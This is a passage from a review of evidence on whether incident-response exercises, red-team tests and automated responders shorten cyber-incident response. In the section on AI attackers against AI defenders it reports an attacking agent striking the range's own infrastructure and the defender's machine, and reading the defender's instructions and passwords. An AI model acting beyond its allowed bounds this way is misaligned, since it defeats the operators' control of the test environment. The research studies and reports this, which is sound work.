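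Results without a randomised control group are harder to interpret. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 fake-email campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or how careful they were. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Because everyone who clicked saw a page, they couldn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the click.

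Pages that showed people how to report a suspicious email, or explained the emotions and mental shortcuts the email exploited, seemed to largely remove the tendency to click again. That tendency was stronger when the next email used similar tricks, which would be surprising if people had learned to recognise those tricks from their mistake.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes a randomised field experiment by Lee and colleagues in which employees did game-like phishing training over several weeks as part of their ordinary work. The trained employees detected and avoided phishing better than an untrained group, although the review doesn't give the size of the effect. The training may have worked because it was longer and more active than a training page that most people close within seconds.

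### How far the phishing results apply to incident response

A failure of phishing training doesn't imply that incident exercises fail. Clicking on a bad link is usually a few seconds' lapse by one distracted person, whereas containing an AI agent may take several people an hour, and all of them know that something is wrong. Trainees also spend hours in an exercise rather than seconds on a web page, and the organisation can correct its procedures afterwards.

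The comparison is closer for detection. An analyst who dismisses a real alert near the end of a shift makes much the same mistake as a nurse who clicks on a phishing email about vacation policy, because both are handling a routine stream of mostly harmless messages. The phishing experiments suggest that a short lesson does little to improve this kind of attention, even when people know that tests occur. Exercises may do more for the steps after detection.

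Teamwork could make the benefit of practice larger or smaller. It could be larger because one person who remembers the exercise can guide everyone else. Lain and colleagues found something similar when employees reported the fake emails. About 10% of reports came within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimated that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, somebody would probably report it within five minutes, so the company would not need all 100 to be alert. But these figures describe the whole workforce and don't show whether training made anyone report faster.

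The benefit could be smaller because a trained analyst may still have to wait for an untrained manager. Phishing experiments can't measure this because each employee succeeds or fails alone.

Good laboratory results for training may not carry over to work. In several large workplace trials, training that had looked good in the laboratory had small, absent or even harmful effects. The evidence for cyber ranges still comes mostly from laboratory studies that quiz students immediately after training. The effect on real work might be large, but the range trials did not measure it.

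### The trial nobody has reported

A better trial would randomly assign whole response teams, since teammates would share what they learned. The teams could come from the regional offices of a large company or the agencies of one government. Researchers would first test each team, pair teams with similar scores, and then randomly assign the two teams in each pair to different training.

Three groups of companies would be more informative than two. The first would do range exercises and fix the problems they exposed. The second would do no exercises but would spend the same number of hours updating their contact lists, listing their agents' credentials and deciding who may order a shutdown. The third would carry on as usual and get the range training after the trial. If the first two groups improved equally, the benefit would come from better preparation, and companies could skip the range.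 All three should get the same notice of tests during the year, so that a reminder alone can't explain the result.

The tests would come without further warning, perhaps six and twelve months later, on randomly chosen shifts. A harmless test agent on the team's normal network would begin changing dummy records without permission. A senior manager would know about the test and be able to stop it. The researchers would use several scenarios of similar difficulty in random order. They would test whoever was on duty, including people who joined after the training, because excluding them would hide the effect of staff turnover.

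The main outcome would be time to contain the agent. The researchers would also report the time from the agent's first harmful action to containment, the share of teams that never contained the agent, and any services that teams shut down unnecessarily. The people scoring the logs would not know which training each team had.

The number of teams needed depends on how much their times vary. Response times are usually lopsided, with a few very slow teams, so it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale:

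```
teams per group = 2 × 7.84 × (s / ln r)²

s    = standard deviation of the logarithm of the teams' times
r    = typical time with training ÷ typical time without it
7.84 = constant for an 80% chance of detecting the effect
       at the usual 5% threshold
```

Suppose s is 0.8, meaning a team one standard deviation slower than typical takes a little over twice as long. To detect a halving of response time (r = 0.5), the trial would need 21 teams in each group. To detect a 30% reduction (r = 0.7), it would need 79 in each, or 237 for all three groups. If results on the first test had a correlation of 0.5 with the later ones, taking them into account would reduce this to about 60 teams per group. The true value of s is unknown, and teams that never contain the agent would complicate the calculation, but the trial would clearly need more than the 18 teams that competed at Locked Shields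 in 2024.

Nobody has reported such a trial, probably in large part because it would take a year or more, occupy hundreds of teams and require managers to accept surprise tests on working systems. A trial with about 40 teams in two groups would be more realistic, but it could miss an improvement of 20% or 30%, which many companies would gladly pay for.

Even the full version would use staged attacks. To learn about real ones, the researchers could also collect records of every incident the teams handled over the next two years. Serious AI incidents would probably be too rare to compare, but stolen passwords and infected laptops are common enough that a large trial might show whether the trained teams contained them sooner.

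## Live exercises, red-team tests and AI agents in cyber ranges

Nobody has reported a trial that follows working response teams, but thousands of people practise on cyber ranges every year, and red teams attack organisations whose staff don't know that a test is under way. Observing these exercises can't prove that practice works, because the teams that practise most may also have the most money and the best staff. It could show how long teams take to detect and contain attacks, and whether they get faster in later exercises, but few organisers publish these times.

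### What the large exercises publish

NATO has held Cyber Coalition every year since 2008, according to U.S. European Command's *USEUCOM bolsters cyber defense by forging partnerships at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (2025). In 2026, about 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 NATO members and five partner countries took part over seven days. Most connected from home, while about 200 exercise leaders worked at a military range in Tallinn, Estonia. Planners write broad storylines, which each country adapts to its own infrastructure. Amid a stream of alarming headlines and misinformation, teams in 2026 defended digital versions of their own countries instead of the imaginary ally used in earlier years.

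The only response time in The Irish Times' account comes from a sergeant major on the Irish team. A map showed which countries' simulated power grids were still working, and she recalled that one of the two Irish teams lost its grid for "maybe 10 or 15 minutes". The other never lost it. This figure is the length of the outage, not the time the team took to detect or contain the attack. The attackers could have been in the network for hours before the outage and kept their access after the team restored power. The article gives no comparable time from an earlier year.

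Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 was larger, with more than 2,500 people from 29 countries and 70 organisations. Up to 40 blue teams each defended part of a range containing over 5,000 virtual systems. They started with one network and were given a second the next day. The monitoring software received up to 800,000 events a second, about 20,000 per team. Those records could have helped the white team determine when each attack began and when defenders first reacted. But Garside, whose company ran the software, writes that the company deleted the data after ten days, which kept storage costs down. He reports no detection or containment times.

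Crossed Swords is smaller and trains people in attack as well as defence. The 2025 edition brought 240 participants from around 40 nations to Tallinn, according to ERR News' *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (2025). In the same article, the exercise's director said that each edition builds on lessons from earlier ones. An officer in the Maryland Air National Guard said in DVIDS's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2026) that the exercise let his people "measurably improve" their detection and response, but the article doesn't include a measurement.

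The 2026 edition of Crossed Swords brought AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme into the offensive training, Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*. He was writing as the exercise began, before any results were available. By contrast, one of Cyber Coalition's planners told The Irish Times that they don't use AI in their exercise, partly because of worries about security and ethics.

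Organisers publish attendance figures, and these have grown. Cyber Coalition had just over 1,300 participants in 2025, according to the defence publisher Janes, so the 2026 figure is an increase of more than a third. Locked Shields began with four nations (SecurityWeek, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026) and now attracts more than 4,000 defenders from 41 (NATO CCDCOE, *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). Governments evidently think the exercises are worth the expense, and they may be right. But rising attendance does not establish that the exercises improve incident response, because it would also rise if the main benefit were meeting foreign colleagues.

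None of these series appears to have published results that follow the same teams over several years. Such comparisons would be difficult because a team with the same name may contain different people. At Locked Shields 2026, Ukraine competed in a joint team with Romania and Moldova (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*). In the Irish team at Cyber Coalition, the electricity company had its largest contingent to date. The scenarios also change, but organisers could hide a similar attack among the new ones each year and record when each returning team noticed it.

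### Red teams that nobody expects

A surprise red-team test of a working organisation is closer to a real incident than any range exercise, because staff get no advance warning. In exercises, that warning makes detection times look shorter than they would be in a real attack.

CISA has published reports on several of these tests, and the defenders often did badly. In 2022 its red team broke into a large critical infrastructure organisation and moved between several of its sites. According to CISA's advisory of February 2023, the organisation had a mature security programme but never detected the red team, even when the team deliberately tried to trigger a response.

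In July 2024, CISA described a second test, which began at a federal civilian agency in early 2023. The agency's defenders had still not noticed the red team when the covert part of the test ended, after about five months. One way in was a server that lacked a security update. The red team promptly reported this to the few officials who knew about the test, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the update and didn't investigate the server thoroughly enough to find the break-in. Even perfect detection would have been of limited use, because the agency responded so slowly when told of a problem.

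After the covert phase, CISA's team worked openly with the agency's security staff to improve their defences. This open phase is probably the most useful part for the staff, who can find out exactly which traces they missed. It can't show how quickly they would notice the next intruder, because they already knew whom they were looking for. Measuring that would require an unannounced test by a different red team, perhaps a year later.

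At another critical infrastructure organisation, which CISA described in November 2024, defenders found evidence of the first break-in but didn't act on it promptly. The organisation that caught and isolated the first intrusion in CISA's 2026 advisory did better. These cases don't show how a typical organisation would do, because CISA chooses which tests to publish and prefers instructive ones. They also don't compare organisations that had rehearsed with others that hadn't.

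Banks run such tests more regularly. In 2014 the Bank of England started CBEST, a scheme in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to threaten a particular firm. The scheme also assesses how well the firm detects and responds to the attacks. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for similar tests across the European Union.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by regulators to do this kind of testing. These firms normally have to test the live systems that support critical or important functions at least every three years. The detailed rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack, during which the defenders don't know about the test. Afterwards, attackers and defenders have to review the attack together, which is known as purple teaming, and the firm has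 to plan repairs.

This could become the best record of whether real detection improves, because the same firms will face surprise attacks repeatedly. However, the individual reports are confidential because they list a bank's weaknesses. The Bank of England publishes summaries of common problems, but not each firm's detection times. A firm might also do better on a second test because the attack was easier, and if many analysts had left since the first test, the better result would show little about what individuals learned.

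### Software that responds by itself

If people can miss an intruder for months, an organisation might prefer to let software respond. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested such software on a Swedish military research range with 37 virtual machines. For two hours, an automated attacker tried to take over machines while simulated employees sent emails, opened files and logged in to other computers. The defending software could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

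The automated defenders received new alerts every 30 seconds and could take one action each time. Two had learned by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), but only one of them had trained with occasional false and missing alerts. A third followed a fixed rule and acted against everything that raised an alert, and a fourth did nothing. The researchers gathered data from 134 sessions and also gave the task to five people with experience of reading security logs.

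They scored cost rather than response time. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability:

```
cost per step = confidentiality + integrity,  for each machine

the attacker controls
              + availability,                 for each machine switched off
              + availability / 2,             for each machine isolated

total cost    = sum over all the steps in the two hours
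```

The payroll server, for example, had ratings of 2, 5 and 5. The defender lost seven points a step if the attacker controlled the server and five if the defender switched it off. Two hours contain about 240 steps, so a defender that switched the server off at the start because of a false alarm would lose about 1,200 points. The table gives the average points lost when simulated employees were active. The wandering attacker explored widely, while the direct one headed for the payroll server.

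| Defender | Wandering: damage | Wandering: disruption | Wandering: total | Direct: damage | Direct: disruption | Direct: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained without false alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
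| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

All three active programs prevented a lot of damage, but only the agent trained with false alerts did better than doing nothing, and only against the wandering attacker. For each point of damage it prevented, that agent caused 0.7 points of disruption against the wandering attacker and 3.4 against the direct one, so the direct attacker's damage would have to count 3.4 times as heavily for the agent to break even with doing nothing. The people caused only about 0.1 and 1.1 points of disruption for each point of damage they prevented.

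The agent trained with false alerts did better than the fixed rule largely because it ignored false alarms. It waited in 94% of its decisions, compared with 88% for the fixed rule. When simulated employees were active and no attacker was present, the alerts wrongly indicated any given attack step in 3.3% of intervals, or about eight times per step over two hours. The fixed rule acted on all of these false signals. Against the direct attacker, the presence of employees roughly doubled the fixed rule's combined damage and disruption. Both increased, and damage may have risen because the attacker made progress while the program was busy with harmless machines.

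Five people are too few for a firm comparison. Three faced the direct attacker, and only one of them scored better than the average for doing nothing. The scoring also favours restraint, because it gives availability a high value. A company that feared the theft of its customers' data might accept far more disruption. Still, the results are a good argument against judging an automated responder by its speed, since one that acts immediately on every alert can quickly shut down the company.

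Nyberg and colleagues describe several mishaps familiar from stand-down drills. Some shutdown commands never took effect because the software's queue was full, but the program treated them as successful. An early version of the isolation command also cut off the machine's security alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. At one point, attacks failed because the attack tool was faulty, but the researchers credited the defenders with stopping them. They discovered the mistake when a defender that did nothing performed just as well. Organisers of human exercises could check their attackers in the same way.

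### AI attackers against AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues did measure response times in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). They set an AI attacker against an AI defender, both built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES. Alias makes one of the two defending models, and CYBER RANGES supplied the two most realistic networks, so both companies had an interest in the results.

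The attacker always used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had the administrators' passwords and a description of the network. One network imitated a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency that an earlier intruder had broken into.

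| Network and defender | Time to detect | Time to contain | Machines lost with no defender | Machines lost with the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | Never contained | 11 | 6 |
| Company, alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | Never contained | 11 | 11 |
| Two organisations, Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 | 0 |
| Two organisations, alias2-mini | Never detected | Never contained | 16 | 0 |

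Fast detection didn't predict a good outcome. On the company network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker much sooner than Opus did. The paper reports a tenfold difference, but its rounded times give a sixfold one. alias2-mini then failed to change the stolen or default passwords the attacker relied on, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took as many machines as it had when nobody was defending. Opus had changed passwords across the network before it noticed the attacker, and the attacker needed about 12 hours instead of four.

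Opus lost in the end because it forgot to change the factory passwords on the monitoring system, whose records contained one of the new passwords. On the other network, alias2-mini never detected the attacker and put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, yet it lost nothing. The network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. This fits Saul's view that preparation matters more than speed.

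The comparison with undefended networks is weaker than it looks, because each defender had only one run per network. On the company network, the 11 machines were taken in the more successful of two attacks without a defender. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker took six machines, the same number as it took when Opus was defending. On the second network, the attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions when there was no defender, while the defended runs each lasted less than seven hours. Opus probably did make a difference there, since an attacker facing no defender had taken three machines in its first four hours, but the drop from 16 machines to zero exaggerates the effect.

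The attacker also generated thousands of alerts, even though the researchers had told it to be stealthy. They acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders' detection look better than it is. Detecting this attacker in 32 minutes is therefore not evidence that an AI defender would have caught CISA's red team, which worked hard to stay hidden.

In simpler, hour-long tests on networks of six and 30 machines, the defenders seemed to do even better. Without a defender, the attacker reached all six targets on the small network and 20 of 30 on the large one. It reached none when every machine had a defender or a single defender controlled them all. But on the large network, the defenders did this by blocking connections until every server was unreachable. The researchers didn't score lost service, whereas the Swedish scoring system would have heavily penalized isolating the entire network.

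The undefended runs suggest how little time human responders may have. The attacker reached its first target after 29 minutes on the small network and 22 on the larger one, while the company network took about four hours. Teams in Cyberbit's exercises needed roughly two hours to detect an attack and begin responding. Teams that slow would respond too late on the first two networks but might still save much of the third. Newer models could be faster than Opus 4.6, and real networks may be harder to attack than test networks.

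In these experiments, the attacking agent sometimes targeted the range's own infrastructure or the defender's machine when the defender blocked it, and the researchers had to tell it explicitly that these were out of bounds. In one run the two agents shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions, including passwords. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then moved the agents to separate machines. A white team should separate them from the start and enforce the boundaries with barriers rather than rely on instructions.

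### Does automation save more time than practice?

No study has timed untrained people, trained people and software responding to the same incident. The Swedish experiment compared software with people but measured cost, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured times but had no human defenders. The 71 minutes that Cyberbit's teams took to begin responding can't be fairly compared with the AI defender's 16 minutes, because the attacks were different, the two measurements may end at different points, and the AI had already prepared the network.

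Automation is almost certainly faster than people at carrying out an action. A program that checks for alerts every 30 seconds can isolate a machine before an analyst has finished reading the message, and practice will not change that. But people were much better at judging which alerts mattered, although they might have been slower to decide, and nobody has reported how much practice would have improved them.

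Software can also help people judge faster without acting on its own. *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant for blue teams on a range that imitates a shipping port. A two-day exercise produced more than 60,000 alert messages, which the researchers cut to about 2,500 by removing background noise and then to 210 by removing duplicates. The assistant discards alerts that look harmless and suggests a response to the rest, based partly on what earlier teams did. Its filter was accurate in tests on recorded alerts, but the researchers didn't measure whether teams that used it responded sooner.

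Claims about faster planning have the same gap. At Crossed Swords 2025, participants planned an operation without AI and then with it. Two organisers, Dall and Hladky (2025), say in *Exercise Crossed Swords* that the AI produced in seconds what would have taken people several hours, but they give no measurements. Participants already knew the problem when they used the AI, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to check its answers, which the organisers say requires expertise. Sarjakivi, in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, compared an AI agent with human experts and concluded that the agent could significantly speed up defensive planning, though people were still needed.

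An organisation could reasonably let software isolate machines whose loss would do little harm, but require a person's approval before it isolates the payroll server. Staff would then need to practise noticing when the software has isolated the wrong machine and reversing it. They would also need a way into the system that the software can't block. When alias2-mini locked itself out, the defence ended for the rest of the session because no human defender was there to let it back in.

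## Surveys, vendor studies and breach statistics

Most claims that practice shortens the response to real incidents come from companies that sell training, insurance or help with breaches. Their figures, unlike those from the experiments, concern real incidents. But several depend on customers' estimates of their own improvement, and hardly any come from comparisons of organisations that differ only in how much they practise.

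### Studies that vendors paid for

The largest claim comes from *The Business Value of SANS* (2025), a SANS-sponsored white paper by the market research company IDC. According to SANS Institute's *Faster Detection, Smarter SOCs*, organisations with SANS-trained teams detected threats 4.2 times faster, in an average of 1.4 hours instead of nearly six, and improved response times by 51.6% and remediation times by 43.8%. The figures cover SANS training in general, so they don't isolate the effect of cyber ranges or team exercises.

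IDC obtained the figures through in-depth interviews, but it is unclear what it compared. SANS describes the detection result both as a lead over other organisations and as a reduction from an earlier average. If IDC compared different organisations, those that pay for SANS courses may also have better tools. If it compared the same organisations before and after training, the result also includes the effect of anything else that changed.

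A figure's label can also mislead. SANS Institute's *Stronger Outcomes Start with Proven Training* advertises "43% faster MTTR". MTTR can stand for mean time to respond, remediate or recover. Here it probably means remediate, since the figure for response was 51.6%.

IDC has found similar benefits for other sponsors. IDC's *The Business Value of Google Threat Intelligence* (2026), which Google sponsored, reports 77% faster detection among customers of a service that supplies information about attackers. If that means a 77% reduction in detection time, it nearly matches the SANS result of 4.2 times faster detection, which is a 76% reduction. Another IDC paper, based on interviews with seven customers of Vectra AI, which sells detection software, reports a 391% return on their spending, compared with 427% for SANS. All three products may be excellent, but interviews with satisfied customers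 are weak evidence of which products made the difference.

SimSpace paid Forrester (2025), another research company, to study its cyber range. This study is more relevant to the question, and Forrester shows its calculations. Forrester interviewed five people whose names SimSpace had supplied, four from large financial companies and one a professor. Based on their answers, it assumed that a hypothetical bank with 20,000 employees would cut its MTTR, here mainly the time to remediate a breach, by 40% in the first year and 50% by the third. It assumed that time to detect would fall by 20% and 30% over the same periods.

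The starting MTTR of 51.3 days came from Forrester's own survey of large financial companies. A 40% cut would save about 20 days, but this figure combines a percentage from one group with a baseline from another, so it doesn't show that any SimSpace customer saved 20 days.

Forrester calculated benefits of $3.9 million over three years, against costs of $1.7 million. About $3.2 million of the benefits depend on faster remediation. Without it, the benefits would fall to about $0.7 million and the bank would lose about $1 million overall. The business case therefore depends mostly on estimates from interviews with five people.

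Those estimates could be wrong even if everyone was honest. Suppose a company's breaches lasted ten days on average before training and eight days afterwards, but one of the breaches before training took 16 days. A manager who remembers that one best may say that response time has halved, when the average fell by 20%. Some of the interviewees' organisations had also hired new executives to lead their preparations, who might have sped up the response without a range. Most had chosen SimSpace without a formal evaluation, partly because their security chiefs knew it from earlier jobs.

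Forrester disclosed the sponsorship, kept editorial control and reduced the estimated benefits from faster response by 15% to allow for risk. But that reduction is small compared with the uncertainty in estimates based on five recollections.

Larger surveys can have the same weakness. CyberDefenders' *Enterprise Cyber Range* cites a 2026 survey of 947 people by SANS and GIAC, in which 47% of organisations blamed skills shortages for slower incident response. The result doesn't show how much time they lost or how much of that time training would recover, though respondents may well be right about the cause.

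### Players who come back

CMD+CTRL Security's *Application Security at Scale* (2025) has far more data than the interview studies. The company analysed 1,173 events on its own cyber ranges between 2019 and 2025, where players completed more than 600,000 challenges. The study's best-known finding is that repeat players scored 126% higher and solved nearly twice as many challenges.

About 70% of the players came from software development, and they looked for flaws in imitation applications, such as a banking website, rather than responding to incidents. A developer who gets better at this may write safer software, which could prevent incidents, but the scores don't measure how quickly anyone would contain one.

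The report describes the 126% in one place as the gap between repeat and first-time players, and in another as how much returning players improved. Help Net Security's *A look inside 1,000 cyber range events* repeated the second description, saying that repeat participants had improved "over time".

The difference matters because only about 32% of players took part more than once, and those who did badly may have been less likely to return. Suppose 68 of 100 players score 2,000 points at their first event and never come back, while the other 32 score 4,000 at every event. The average first score is 2,640, so returning players score 52% higher than first-time players even though nobody has improved. Following the same people would remove this error, known as survivorship bias, but those who stopped improving might still drop out, and some returning players may have seen the same challenges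 before.

Repeat players gained an average of 3,317 points, yet the average score per event was between 843 and 1,029 in every experience group. The two figures can hardly be on the same scale. If the larger one adds up points from several events, repeat players would score more because they played more often. Some of the improvement is probably real, since most people get better at puzzles with practice, but the 126% figure is not a reliable measure of it.

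### What breach statistics measure

Managers often judge a training programme by comparing their own detection time with an industry average. The published averages differ enormously.

| Time to detect | Source | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 hours | IDC, for SANS | Average for threats at organisations with SANS-trained teams |
| 14 days | Mandiant | Median for intrusions it investigated in 2025 |
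| 24 days | Verizon, cited by SANS Institute | Median for breaches |
| 52.1 days | Forrester's survey | Average for large financial companies |
| 183 days | IBM | Average for breaches at 602 organisations |

Different definitions account for much of this range, since an organisation may detect dozens of minor threats within hours and miss one serious breach for a year. The table also mixes averages with medians. A company that detects most threats in two days would look slow compared with the first figure and very fast compared with the last, whether or not it had ever held an exercise.

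The 14-day figure comes from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches for clients. The median time an intruder went unnoticed rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, but the share of intrusions that organisations detected themselves also rose, from 43% to 52%. In 2025, outsiders such as other companies or the police alerted organisations to another 34%, and the attackers announced the remaining 14%.

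Mandiant attributes the longer time mainly to espionage and to North Koreans who obtain remote IT jobs under false pretences. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. Because the mix of attackers changed, defenders could have become better at catching every type of intruder even though the overall median rose.

Improvements in these statistics call for the same caution. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to ten in 2023, as exercises became more common. But ransomware also spread, which would shorten the median even if analysts had learned nothing, because ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid. In 2025, attackers notified the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases.

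IBM worked with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, on its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). The report covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives their average times as 183 days to identify the breach and another 64 to contain it.

A sample that includes only breached organisations could understate the benefit of practice. If an exercise helps a team stop an intruder before any data leaves, the organisation has no breach and doesn't appear in the figures. The well-rehearsed organisations that do appear may have faced unusually difficult attacks, which would make their response look slow.

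IBM also looks for factors that go with cheaper breaches. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a peer-reviewed review of 18 studies, reports that IBM examined 26 such factors in its 2023 edition. Having and testing an incident response plan was associated with the third-largest saving, after secure software development and employee training. This result combines planning with testing, so a company with a good plan and no exercises might have done nearly as well. It also concerns cost, which depends on much more than speed.

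IBM's 2026 report puts the average cost of a breach that lasted more than 200 days at $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* concludes that companies should keep investing in tabletop exercises, among other things. But the figures don't show that exercises make breaches shorter, and acting faster might not save the whole difference, because large, complicated breaches both last longer and cost more.

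### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims record losses that companies reported at the time, so they don't rely on memory. Analysts at the insurance broker Marsh compared thousands of organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with claims data, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reported that organisations which regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach drills were 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber event.

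A 13% difference is modest. If 10 in 100 organisations without exercises had a claim, 8.7 in 100 with exercises would. At those rates, a study would need about 7,900 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Marsh's announcement gives neither the claim rate nor a margin of error, so chance might explain part of the result.

The result is also surprising because Marsh measured whether organisations had a claim, not how fast they responded, and practising what to do after a break-in wouldn't obviously prevent one. Marsh's explanation is that planning encourages better security overall. That could happen if an exercise exposes a weakness and the company fixes it. Perhaps practised teams also stop some intrusions before they become expensive enough to claim for. But careful companies may both hold exercises and maintain good security, without one causing the other.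 Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* adds that organisations with outside responders under contract also did better, and these may often be the same organisations that hold exercises.

Marsh described its method in more detail for an earlier study, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. For each security measure, the analysts calculated a "signal strength":

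```
signal strength = share with a claim among firms WITHOUT the measure
                  --------------------------------------------------
                  share with a claim among firms WITH the measure
```

A value above one means that firms with the measure had fewer claims. The highest was 5.58, for software that enforces secure settings across a company's systems. The 13% reduction for exercises would be about 1.15 on this scale. The analysts assessed each measure without adjusting for the others. They left out response planning because they expected it to affect how bad incidents were rather than how often they occurred.

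In the earlier results, requiring multi-factor authentication, an extra check at login, for administrators had a signal strength of 0.85. Taken literally, this means firms with this protection were about 18% more likely to have a claim. The extra check is unlikely to have caused those claims. The firms that required it may have been larger or attacked more often, or the result may be chance. An error of the same size could create the 13% advantage for exercises, or hide a benefit twice as large.

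### How a gap can arise without any effect

In an invented example, 50 well-funded firms each contain breaches in 20 days, and 50 poorly funded firms each take 60. Exercises don't change the containment time in either group, but 40 of the well-funded firms hold them, compared with 10 of the poorly funded firms.

```
firms with exercises:     (40 × 20 + 10 × 60) / 50 = 28 days
firms without exercises:  (10 × 20 + 40 × 60) / 50 = 52 days
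```

Firms that hold exercises contain breaches 24 days faster, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that its customers contain breaches in almost half the time. The whole gap comes from confounding by funding, which makes firms both more likely to hold exercises and quicker to contain breaches.

An analyst who knew each firm's security budget could compare well-funded firms only with each other, and the gap would disappear. In practice, the analyst may have to use something easier to observe than budget, such as firm size. Suppose 80% of the well-funded firms are large and 80% of the poorly funded ones are small, whether or not they hold exercises.

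| Firms compared | With exercises | Without exercises | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 28 days | 52 days | 24 days |
| Large firms | 22.4 days | 40 days | 17.6 days |
| Small firms | 40 days | 57.6 days | 17.6 days |
| Well-funded firms | 20 days | 20 days | None |
| Poorly funded firms | 60 days | 60 days | None |

Adjusting for company size removes only about a quarter of the false gap, so a study that controls for it may still mostly measure differences in companies' financial resources.

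*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reports that among ransomware victims, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a company restore its files. The likely explanation is that well-run companies both use it and are better able to recover.

Confounding can also make a useful measure look worse than it is. The review notes that financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing heavily in security, because criminals target them. If these firms also hold the most exercises, a simple comparison between firms could hide a real benefit.

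### How much weight the associations deserve

Results that don't come from randomised trials can still be useful. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* argues that correlations are useful when technical understanding supports them and several studies agree. Installing security updates quickly meets both conditions, because it closes holes that attackers are known to use and ranked near the top in several studies. The reviewers were also reassured that the industry studies mostly favoured routine work over products their sponsors could sell.

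The case for exercises is similar but weaker. Practice could plausibly help, since it can expose a wrong contact list or a missing credential, and both IBM and Marsh found associations in the expected direction. But IBM measured cost and Marsh measured the chance of a claim, so neither confirms that exercises make response faster. The evidence would be worth taking seriously if firms with exercises still contained breaches sooner after adjusting for size, security spending, industry and type of attack. It would be stronger still if firms that practised more often were faster than those that practised once a year.

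None of these sources appears to have published such an analysis, which would need to include at least the size of each organization. The review reports that revenue was the strongest predictor of claims in one insurance study. In another study, of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

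The sources don't isolate AI incidents in a useful way either. IBM reports that a quarter of malicious attacks in its 2026 sample were "AI-driven" and estimates that these added about $1 million to the cost of a breach. The label mostly covers ordinary intrusions in which criminals used AI for impersonation or malware. One category, model inversion, does involve an attack on an AI system, in which the attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct sensitive training data. IBM puts the average cost at $6 million. These figures don't show whether organisations that had rehearsed such an attack contained it sooner.

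Mandiant's figures mostly cover conventional intrusions. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) wrote that the company does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. Breach statistics would not normally include an incident in which an agent exceeded its limits without an intruder, unless the incident exposed data or led to a claim.

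## Evidence from medical and emergency drills

Maternity wards offer more direct evidence on whether drills work than breach statistics do. Their worst emergencies are rare, a team has to act within minutes, and staff record the times. Several hospitals have compared how they handled real emergencies before and after they began drilling whole teams.

### Umbilical cord prolapse

In a cord prolapse, the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby, whose body can press on it and cut off the oxygen. Staff have to keep pressure off the cord and deliver the baby quickly, usually by caesarean. In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol introduced PROMPT, a course in which midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists rehearse such emergencies together. Siassakos and colleagues (2009) compared 34 cases from 1993–1999 with 28 from 2001–2007. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program*, a review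 from an American hospital, reports that the interval from diagnosis to delivery fell from 25 minutes to 14.5 (p < 0.001).

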